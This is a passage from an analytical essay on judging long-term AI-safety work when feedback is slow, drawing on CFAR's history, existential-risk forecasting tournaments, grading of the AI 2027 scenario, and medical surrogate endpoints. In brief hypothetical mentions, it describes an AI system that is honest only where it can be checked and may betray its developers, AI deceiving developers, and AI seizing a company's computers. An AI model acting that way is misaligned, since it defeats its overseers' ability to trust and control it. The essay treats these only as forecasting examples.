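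Players finish the beer game in an afternoon. The number of decisions people make before they see a result probably matters more than the number of hours, so researchers can compress time to some extent. Sterman's *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989) describes another of his experiments, on capital investment, in which each round stood for two years. A foundation that makes grants every year and waits five years for graduates is in much the same position as a distributor who orders beer every week and waits several weeks for delivery.

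The comparison is loose in other respects. The foundation's directors can spend months on a decision, hire analysts and keep a list of everything still on the way. First-time players can do little of this, so the experiments may exaggerate how badly a careful organisation would do. But unlike the directors, players know exactly how the game scores them, get a result before they go home, and can play again, which is how Fu and Gonzalez's players improved.

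I therefore trust the experiments as evidence that people find delays hard, but much less as a guide to how large the errors would be over decades. They also provide little evidence about what people do when the result never comes.

### How quick signals replace slow ones

People rarely work without any feedback. When the result they care about is slow, other responses arrive quickly, such as a student's thanks or a donor's decision to renew a grant. People can act on these the same week and usually enjoy getting them, so they gradually put more effort into whatever produces them. This tendency grows stronger as delays lengthen. In experiments with a simulated service firm, longer delays led participants, including experienced managers, towards options with rapid returns.

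This can happen even when people sincerely want to lower the risk and believe they are doing so. For example, the foundation's training course might have ten sessions, and each year the organisers might replace the two that students rated lowest. Nobody yet knows which sessions produce better safety researchers. If ratings are unrelated to usefulness, they will rise each year while the course becomes no more useful. If students tend to give low ratings to the most useful sessions because they are difficult, the course will get worse as its ratings rise.

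Quick signals do no harm as long as they track the result that arrives later. One reason to doubt that they will keep tracking it is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim at it.

### The Center for Applied Rationality

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), founded in 2012, taught techniques for clearer thinking at multi-day workshops. It concentrated on fairly small groups of people who might do a lot of good, for example by working on AI safety. Anna Salamon had helped to lead CFAR from its early days. In *Comment reply*, a long post on the forum LessWrong, Salamon (2022) tried to explain why CFAR had made less progress than she had hoped towards "a real art of rationality". She labelled the post "personal guesswork" and had not consulted most of the other people involved.

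By Salamon's account, CFAR's staff kept or dropped parts of the course according to how useful they found them, how much students liked them and how much students seemed to change, including at follow-ups months or years later. They paid too little attention to whether the techniques helped anyone make lasting progress on problems in the outside world. Checking this is slow, and the answer may be unwelcome. Salamon thought that an instructor who started out interested in both approaches would naturally spend more and more time on the one that didn't require this check.

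She had hoped that concern about AI safety would prevent this, since only techniques that really worked would help humanity survive. But it took far too long to find out whether anything was helping AI safety, while she had plenty of evidence about whether a technique moved people into AI safety careers, impressed them, or made them more likely to defer to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group with close ties to CFAR. Programmes that supported MIRI's research sometimes provided better feedback, because staff could see a technique help with a concrete problem.

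Salamon's main example is a technique called "internal double crux". Participants spent about ninety minutes in conversation with themselves about whether the risk from AI was real, trying to reconcile their abstract beliefs with their gut expectations. Salamon had based the technique partly on how mathematicians go back over a proof until the theorem feels obvious as well as proven. She intended it to improve people's reasoning, and she agreed that CFAR should help people think without persuading them of anything. But she featured it prominently in workshops on AI risk largely because it often seemed to persuade people to take that risk seriously.

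That signal could not show whether the technique did what she intended. Participants would go home more worried about AI if it helped them see a real danger, but also if it helped them talk themselves into things.

In hindsight, Salamon suspected that people had often used the technique to overrule their own doubts. She describes a man she calls Bob, who had burnt out badly while working on AI safety. After a session with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burning out, and he went back to the work. About a year later he burnt out again. She had several similar stories about other people and other inner disagreements.

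The wish to persuade also affected Salamon's own behaviour. Between 2018 and 2020, CFAR ran workshops for computer scientists, partly to recruit for MIRI. MIRI kept some of its research private, so Salamon reasoned that participants needed another way to judge how well its people thought. She therefore avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, and often kept quiet about her views when they went against MIRI's and seemed likely to be wrong. She now thinks this made honest conversation harder.

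Several readers disputed parts of the account in the comments. One participant remembered internal double crux quite differently. They recalled being told to stay open to either answer and to give the less verbal side room to express itself, and said the exercise had taught them to listen to that side. They doubted that Bob's case was typical. Another reader thought CFAR had got quite far, and Salamon replied with a list of what she believed it had achieved, including several useful techniques and introductions between people who were glad to meet and would not otherwise have met.

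A former staff member suggested that the training might take ten years to produce results, and that people who seemed to progress quickly might mislead their teachers. If so, CFAR's feedback was even worse than Salamon described, but it was also too early to conclude that the training had failed.

Long delays in AI safety only partly explain why CFAR lacked better evidence, because it could have tested its techniques in areas where results come sooner. One commenter asked why it had not first tried them on people outside AI research. Another had hoped for "rationality trials", practical challenges that would be hard to game and would predict performance in real situations. Someone familiar with CFAR replied that such tests were hard to design and that they knew of no sustained attempt by CFAR to create them. This fits Salamon's view that quick, agreeable signals draw people away from slow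 checks, but it also suggests that CFAR had some choice about how much feedback it got.

Slow feedback is also only one of the causes Salamon proposes. She thinks people's desire for status and control did damage, and that anyone who changes how their own mind works may weaken the faculties they need to notice mistakes. With one organisation and no comparison group, nobody can tell how much each cause contributed. The case is good evidence that sincere people can come to reward persuasion while trying to teach reasoning, but weak evidence about how often this happens.

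### Reality-masking puzzles

*Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (Salamon, 2020) describes a related trap. Salamon uses "puzzle" to mean any situation that gets a person to tinker and learn from the response. A child who whittles a stick learns how wood and knives behave, so the puzzle reveals reality. Some months into a job as a maths tutor, Salamon realised that she had unconsciously learned how to get students to act as though her explanations made sense, even when they did not. Students nodded within seconds, and she became better at getting nods, which hid from her how much they had understood. She calls a puzzle reality-masking when what a person learns from it hides reality in this way.

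The same activity can be reality-revealing or reality-masking, depending on the person and the incentives. Ben Pace, another LessWrong writer, commented that he had tutored maths without noticing the problem, perhaps because nobody was paying him and he had little reason to show results. Salamon agreed that puzzles differ from person to person. She compared reality-masking to rationalisation that several people can take part in together, but said she was not satisfied with her definition.

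In the same post, Salamon guessed that CFAR had done a significant but not overwhelming amount of reality-masking. People arrive at a workshop with habits, such as dismissing claims that sound absurd, that protect them from bad arguments. These habits also stop them from thinking about AI risk, so an instructor who tries to help them think about it may weaken the habits. The participants may then accept a strange claim that is true, and later find it harder to reject strange claims that are false. This is especially dangerous in a field where events seldom expose false claims quickly.

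Salamon had also talked with a few hundred people who were coming to take the singularity seriously, and saw many of them become disoriented. Some agonised over whether they could still justify buying a hot cocoa. Others could no longer relax with friends or enjoy a hobby, or assumed that a stranger at a leading organisation knew better than they did what career they should follow. She compared this to losing a childhood religion, after which people may struggle for a time to say why they should get out of bed, even though they always had other good reasons to.

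Pace recognised much of this from his time at university. Before conversations he would list ten or fifteen topics and try to work out which were the most useful. This habit wore his friends out. On his twentieth birthday he gave ten of them a half-hour slide presentation on his life plan. A week later he realised the presentation explained how to judge a plan but not how to come up with one. He saw these difficulties as temporary, and thought engaging with such ideas had greatly improved his life overall.

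Kaj Sotala, who had experienced most of the disruptions on Salamon's list, traced his own to guilt and feelings of worthlessness he already had. A demanding moral outlook gave him new reasons to feel this way, since he could never say that he had done enough and could rest. Another commenter, rosehadshar, had taken a job she disliked because she felt she had lost an argument about how to do good. Reading a D. H. Lawrence novel convinced her to stop. She later returned to work on the long-term future, pushed herself too hard and became exhausted again.

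These recollections come from people who chose to reply to a post on the subject, so they cannot show how common such experiences are or whether missing feedback causes them. Sotala's account suggests that missing feedback may at least make them worse. Someone trying to save humanity never gets a sign that it is all right to stop, as a doctor does when the patients are stable at the end of a shift.

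Two other commenters recommended choosing work because it is interesting rather than because it is important. One argued that people can tell directly whether something interests them, whereas importance is hard to judge and they can never be sure they have got it right. Choosing by interest may well protect people from some kinds of self-deception. But interest, like praise, is a quick signal, and it can draw a researcher away from the most useful work just as easily.

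## Can short-range forecasts show whose long-range judgement to trust?

The directors of the ten-year AI-risk programme cannot wait until 2100 to find out which of their advisers was right about extinction. But they could ask each adviser dozens of questions about the coming year, such as how well AI systems will do on a mathematics test, and see whose answers are most accurate. If the same advisers did well year after year, the directors might give more weight to their forecasts for 2100.

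Judging long-range forecasters by their short-range forecasts assumes that both kinds of forecast take the same skills. Some skills probably carry over. Someone who checks how often similar things have happened before, and who notices when hope is biasing their judgement, should forecast better over any period. But a forecast about extinction also depends on a view of how machines far more capable than people would behave, and questions about next year hardly test that view.

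How far short-range forecasting skill carries over to long-range judgement makes a practical difference. Say one adviser puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 20%. The directors trust them equally, so their estimate is the average, 10.5%. The first adviser then wins a year-long forecasting contest. If the directors think the winner is twice as likely as the loser to have the better long-range judgement, they should weight the two estimates two to one, which gives about 7.3%. If short-range skill is unrelated to long-range judgement, they should stay at 10.5%.

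### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

To find out whether such a link exists, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts in these fields. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on questions that resolve within about two years. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could earn money for being accurate and for persuading others.

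The experts and superforecasters disagreed sharply about the long run. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. They disagreed most about AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters at 0.38%. Few people changed their minds during the tournament.

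Waiting a few years would not show which group was right. AI experts gave a 0.02% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030, and superforecasters gave 0.0001%. These estimates differ by a factor of 200, but both groups were almost certain that humanity would survive. If an observer trusted them equally in 2022, humanity's survival to 2030 should raise their confidence in the superforecasters' figure from 50% to only about 50.005%. The institute therefore hoped to learn more from questions on which the groups were less certain of the outcome.

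By mid-2025 it could score 38 of the 172. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

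However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. This is a poor reason to rely on them for existential risk, because always predicting no change would also give a perfect record on human extinction until it happened.

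Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions were about benchmarks, standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems. Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| AI result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
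|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts may have expected faster progress in technology generally, which would explain why they were closer on AI and further off on climate. If so, their better AI forecasts do not necessarily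 reflect a deeper understanding of AI.

### A null result and its limits

The institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so a funder cannot use the accuracy scores to choose between high and low risk estimates.

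Short-range skill could still be useful at long range. The institute measured whether accurate people gave higher or lower estimates, but could not measure whether their estimates were better. For example, the true risk might be 5%, with four skilled forecasters all saying about 5% and four unskilled ones saying 0.1%, 0.1%, 10% and 10%. The average estimate would be almost the same in both groups, so skill would have practically no correlation with how high the estimates were, even though the skilled forecasters would be much closer to the truth.

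A real correlation could also be hard to detect with so little data. If a quarter of the variation in people's scores on 38 questions reflected lasting skill and the rest reflected luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would show up as about 0.15. A study with 169 participants would have about an even chance of distinguishing that from zero.

The risk estimates may also be unstable. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds than when it asked for percentages. An institute employee replied that this had surprised the staff, though he expected tournament participants to be less affected by the format of the question.

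The experts were less wrong about AI progress, which is some reason to trust them on AI risk as well, because anyone who expects advanced AI to arrive late will probably also think it less likely to kill everyone this century. But most of the disagreement about risk seems to have another source. Among the participants who answered a follow-up survey, superforecasters had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% during the tournament and AI experts had put it at 2%, about nine times as high. When asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 1% and the experts raised theirs to 6%, which was still six times as high. Only about twenty experts answered, and the survey's extinction question was worded slightly differently from the tournament's, so the exact ratios are only rough. Still, the groups seem to have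 disagreed mainly about what such AI would do, and the Olympiad result is little evidence of who is right about that.

More questions will resolve in 2030. The institute can then check whether people who forecast accurately over eight years hold different views on extinction from those who did so over two or three. One of the questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If the fastest current forecasts of the transition are right, these results will come too late for much of the work they might have guided.

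### Forecasts that ran for decades

A more direct approach is to check how old long-range forecasts turned out. Luke Muehlhauser tried this in 2019 for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far it could rely on predictions ten or more years ahead. In his review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he concludes that it is hard to learn much of value from the historical record.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Others are precise but hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants in 2000, but researchers hired by Open Philanthropy could not find figures for that exact year. Forecasters also rarely recorded how confident they were, which makes it impossible to assess their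 calibration.

A long list of correct predictions may mean little if they were easy, such as a prediction that the world's population would exceed five billion in ten years' time. To judge skill, researchers need to compare a forecast with what a simple method would have produced at the time, and they usually cannot. They also tend not to know how hard the forecasters were trying, since Muehlhauser found that the people behind even the most prominent exercises apparently never went back to check their forecasts. When some forecasters did better than others, the studies could rarely show why.

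Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these problems, but Tetlock's 25-year forecasts were not due until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored them. Tetlock had asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether countries' borders would change.

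Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower is better, so a 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. When specialists gave a country better than even odds of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Over 10 and 25 years, the specialists even beat a rule that used the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

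On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as the horizon lengthened. So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but subject expertise does not guarantee that ability. Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading too much into the forecasters' success. The researchers had picked slow-moving quantities to give forecasters a fair chance, the period was fairly calm, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country.

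The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war. The nuclear specialists, who had a better record on other questions, put it at 5% over 10 years and 11% over 25, compared with 13% and 18% from the rest. But the specialists gave 29% over 50 years and 40% over 100, close to the 30% and 42% from the rest. Choosing the specialists' forecast over the others' would therefore barely change the estimated risk to 2097.

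The specialists' good score on nuclear war is weak evidence of good judgement. No nuclear war happened, so whoever gave the lowest probability scored best, whether or not the risk was really low. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, at 0.85 against 0.73. Forecasts of existential risk have the same problem, because whoever gives the lowest probability will score best in every year before a catastrophe.

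One way to check long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcome is to see whether a person's estimates for different periods fit together. If the risk of an event is constant and someone gives it a 20% chance over 5 years, they should give it 36% over 10 years and about 67% over 25. In Tetlock and colleagues' data, most people who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little as the period grew. The foundation could catch such mistakes in an afternoon. But a forecaster who expects a 1% risk every year and one who expects a 0.01% risk can both be consistent, so the check can't be used to tell which of them is right.

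### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tried to make its view of the transition easier to check by writing it out in detail. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI progress up to 2027, when a fictional company fully automates its coding and reaches superintelligence. The scenario includes numerical predictions that readers can compare with events as they happen.

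The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By mid-2025 the best AI system scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, compared with the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion predicted. But its valuation was $500 billion in October, and the AI 2027 scenario had a leading company reaching that figure in June.

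The overall figure depends on choices the group made after seeing the results. Averaging the fifteen predictions individually would have given 75%, but seven were about computing power, so the group averaged across categories to keep these from dominating. The length of coding task that AI could handle had grown at 104% of the expected rate when compared with a central run of the group's 2025 model, but at 66% when compared with a curve the group had published by mistake. The group disclosed both problems and published its calculations, which is more than most forecasters do, though an independent grader might have weighed the problems differently.

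If the 65% pace had continued, the scenario's progress from automated coding to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power to slow, so it adjusted these dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. One of its members, Eli Lifland, didn't expect coding to be automated until the early 2030s. Later in 2026, however, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI would be able to replace a company's whole research staff in 2027. So feedback on the pace of AI does reach forecasters in time to change their minds, and within a year it had led these forecasters to move their dates both later and earlier.

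They have had much less feedback on the consequences. The scenario describes a company whose researchers cannot tell whether their AI system is truly honest or has only learned to be honest where they can check. Researchers could face that uncertainty whether or not the system would later betray its developers, so even a correct prediction of this kind cannot help anyone judge whether a betrayal will follow. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong similarly complained that people can grade claims about AI's abilities rigorously but cannot grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong.

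Another reader quoted a warning about grading forecasts piece by piece. The researcher Ajeya Cotra built a well-known model of when transformative AI would arrive. She predicted company spending and the price of computing power fairly accurately, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the true figure was nearer 200%. This error, together with a few smaller ones in the same direction, made her predicted date inaccurate. Anyone who had checked only spending and computing costs would have thought the model was doing well.

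### Scoring forecasters against each other

If no outcome is available, forecasters can still compare their answers with one another. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing good forecasters into two separate groups and paying each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median forecast. Someone who expects the others to research a question carefully should then do best by researching it carefully too.

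Their example question is how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie each win a prize if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, since nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer, their best choice is to do it too.

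Forecasters can use this method for questions whose answers will never be observed, including counterfactual ones. The foundation could ask two panels for the chance of existential catastrophe if it closed tomorrow and if it carried on, and treat the difference as an estimate of its effect. The panels would imagine the closure happening at once, with everything else the same, so they would not have to consider what sort of world would have led to it. Karger and colleagues tried this with 13 policies against COVID-19, asking two teams of a dozen excellent forecasters how many deaths each policy would prevent.

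They also ran an experiment in which 1,284 people recruited online forecast things like oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases about three and a half weeks ahead. One group expected prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. On the main measure, the matching group was as accurate as the accuracy group, and both did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered their full range of uncertainty, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring gets people to make an effort, but weak evidence about questions decades away, where even a lot of effort may not produce reliable forecasts.

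The main weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement, so it cannot detect a mistake that everyone shares. If the institute had used it for the Olympiad question, someone who gave AI a 60% chance of a gold medal by July 2025 would have scored badly, because superforecasters gave 2.3%. A forecaster who expected that score would have done better to report something close to 2.3% instead of their own, more accurate estimate.

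Karger and colleagues expect large teams to reduce a related problem, which is that people might leave out facts the other group doesn't have. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only about 0.5%. Large teams help less with arguments, because 50 people with similar assumptions can all read the same argument and dismiss it.

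In the 2022 tournament, the institute used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. High scorers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put the risk from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. If reciprocal scores reflect long-range accuracy, this is a reason to worry less. But superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know each other's opinions.

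### Questions that would change people's minds

Another approach is to look for nearer events that would change what people believe about the far future. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and which events before then would shift their answers most. They turned the replies into 75 precise questions. Each event is drawn as a fork in a tree, with a different estimate of extinction risk on each branch.

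For example, a forecaster might put the risk at 10% and think there is a 20% chance that an AI system will seize control of a major company's computers by 2030. If it happens, the forecaster would raise the risk estimate to 26%, and if not, lower it to 6%. These figures are consistent, since 20% of 26 plus 80% of 6 is 10. On average, learning the answer would change the estimate by 6.4 percentage points. Suppose another event would raise the estimate to 90% but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Learning whether it happened would change the estimate by only about 0.16 points on average, so it is hardly worth asking about.

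McCaslin and colleagues had eight superforecasters similarly rate some of the new questions and ten popular AI questions from existing forecasting websites. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. One of the best was whether AI systems would take away many people's basic rights, for instance by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

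Even the best question scored only 6.34% on a scale where 100% is the most that any question could be worth, and the best of the popular ones scored 0.28%. The top-scoring question was about AI causing large numbers of deaths and an ineffective response to them. Such an event might persuade many sceptics, but nobody would want to wait for it before acting. Producing the questions also took more than 20 long interviews, and the ratings came from only eight people.

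A conditional tree also records how people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how they would or should. Participants in the 2022 tournament exchanged arguments for months and hardly changed their estimates. Someone who says in 2024 that a certain event would triple their estimate of the risk may find, once it happens, that it was not quite the event they had in mind. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that further research could check this when their questions begin to resolve in 2030. The foundation could run the same test on itself by writing down in 2027 which events would make it move money from research to policy, and then seeing whether it does.

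## When can an intermediate milestone stand in for the final outcome?

Forecasts of nearer events can change how worried the foundation's directors are, but they do not show whether the foundation is helping. To judge that, people usually look at milestones, the results a plan aims to produce on the way to its goal. The foundation cannot observe whether existential risk is falling, so it can instead count how many AI developers use its tests, though this count is useful only if testing makes a good outcome more likely.

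### The milestone formula

Suppose an effort raises the chance of a milestone from m₀ to m₁. Let g₁ be the chance of a good outcome if the milestone happens, and g₀ the chance if it does not. The overall chance of a good outcome is then m₁g₁ + (1 − m₁)g₀ with the effort, and m₀g₁ + (1 − m₀)g₀ without it. Subtracting one from the other gives

change in the chance of a good outcome = (m₁ − m₀) × (g₁ − g₀)

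Call m₁ − m₀ the effort's lift and g₁ − g₀ the milestone's worth.

Suppose the foundation raises the chance that all the leading developers adopt its tests from 20% to 50%, and adoption raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 62%. The foundation's work then raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.3 × 2, or 0.6, percentage points. But perhaps the tests miss the most dangerous systems and give developers false confidence, so that adoption lowers the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 58%. The foundation's work would then lower that chance by 0.6 points. Its annual report would show the same rise in adoption in both cases.

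Milestones can provide good feedback about lift. Suppose an observer is 50% confident that the effort raised the chance of adoption from 20% to 50%, and otherwise thinks it stayed at 20%. If adoption happens, that confidence should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%. Humanity's survival would raise the same observer's confidence in the whole programme to only 50.3%. But adoption is equally likely whether it is worth plus 2 points or minus 2, so the fact that it happened is no evidence of its worth.

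The formula also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the milestone causes the difference between g₁ and g₀, rather than just being more common among developers who were already careful. The second is that the effort affects the outcome only through the milestone. Suppose the campaign for the tests also persuades politicians to drop a stricter law, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by 1 point whether or not developers adopt the tests. The total effect is then 0.6 − 1, a loss of 0.4 points, even though adoption itself is good.

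### What makes a surrogate valid

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. They often judge a treatment by a surrogate, an early outcome used in place of a later one, such as tumour size in place of survival. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming point out in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that trials that measure how patients feel, function or survive take substantial resources, so researchers have a strong incentive to find designs with fewer patients and shorter follow-up.

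Researchers had often accepted a surrogate because it correlated with the outcome they cared about. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition, under which a treatment should affect the surrogate if and only if it affects the true outcome. A valid test for an effect on the surrogate is then also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome.

To make this usable, Prentice gave two criteria. Let λ be the rate at which the true outcome, such as death, occurs at time t. Let S be the history of the surrogate up to then, and x the treatment. The criteria are

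λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S)

λ(t; S) ≠ λ(t)

The equation requires the surrogate to capture everything the treatment does to the outcome. If two patients have the same blood-pressure history, knowing which drug each took should not help predict which will die. The second line requires the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome. Prentice also had to exclude cases in which a treatment changes the surrogate in several ways whose effects on the outcome exactly cancel.

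A surrogate that works for one treatment may fail for another. In one of Prentice's examples, smoking might be a good surrogate for lung cancer when comparing educational programmes to prevent the disease, but it would be useless when comparing preventive drugs, because those drugs would not work by getting people to smoke less. Similarly, the number of developers using a safety test might be a fair measure of a campaign to spread a good test, but a poor basis for choosing between two tests.

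Even defining a surrogate can be hard. Prentice considered using "advanced" breast cancer in place of death from breast cancer to judge screening programmes. The definition has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out carry almost no risk of death. It also has to be narrow enough that, among women who meet it, those who had screening are no more likely to survive than those who did not. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet. The foundation would have the same trouble defining "adoption". If running a test once counts, many adopters will be no safer, but if only developers who act on every result count, the foundation may overlook much of the good it does.

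The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reproduces Fleming and DeMets's list of four ways surrogates fail. Each of these failures has a counterpart in the foundation's programme.

| How the surrogate fails | What this could look like if the surrogate is adoption of the tests |
|---|---|
| It is not on the causal path to the harm | Careful developers adopt the tests and also avoid catastrophe, but the tests prevent nothing |
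| The harm has several causes, and the action affects only the one that runs through the surrogate | The tests catch AI systems that deceive their developers, and a small group seizes power with an obedient one |
| The action works by a route that the surrogate does not pick up | The foundation's graduates make developers more careful in ways that adoption figures miss |
| The action has effects unrelated to the harm it targets | The foundation's research also helps developers build more capable systems sooner |

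The third failure would make the programme look less useful than it is. The others could make it look better.

### A heart drug that reached its milestone

Some people develop extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and they are more likely to die suddenly than those who don't. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began, nobody knew whether suppressing them also prevented deaths (*Preliminary report*, 1989). Many doctors were prescribing the drugs anyway. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking one of them when the trial's results came out (Maloney, 1989).

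*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes how researchers first gave patients the drugs and admitted to the main trial only those whose extra heartbeats fell by at least 80%. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. The drugs had therefore already reached their milestone in every patient in the main trial.

Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. They continued with a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that part early too because of excess deaths.

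In the milestone formula, the lift was large but the total effect was harmful. Perhaps suppressing the beats was itself dangerous, or perhaps it helped a little while the drugs did more harm by another route. We cannot tell which from the death counts, but the counts were enough to change what doctors did, because the trial had a placebo group and the deaths came within a year. If the deaths had come thirty years later, doctors might have kept counting suppressed beats as successes.

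People can also read too much into a surrogate's failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors later applied the CAST result to patients with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence that flecainide harmed those patients. A surrogate that misleads in one group of patients may still be sound in another, which is the reverse of Prentice's point.

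### Combining early results into a forecast of later ones

Economists have tried to go further than Prentice and estimate the size of a long-term effect from early results. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine two datasets. One comes from an experiment and shows who received the treatment and their early results, but not yet their long-term outcomes. The other contains early results and long-term outcomes, but not who received the treatment. The researchers use the second dataset to learn how early results predict the long-term outcome. They then predict that outcome for each person in the experiment, which they call the surrogate index, and use these predictions to estimate the treatment's long-term effect.

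Suppose smaller classes raise pupils' maths scores by 4 points and their reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra point in maths goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 1 percentage point higher chance. Smaller classes are therefore predicted to raise the chance of finishing school by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1, or 4 percentage points.

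The method needs three assumptions. The experiment must compare similar people, which random assignment ensures. The early results must capture the treatment's whole effect on the final outcome, as Prentice required. The early results must also predict that outcome the same way in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme from the late 1980s. In Riverside, researchers had assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group, then followed them for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues hid the later Riverside results and tried to predict them from the early ones, using records of 13,725 people at three other sites. They compared the index with a simple method that assumes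 the effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of Riverside data | Effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

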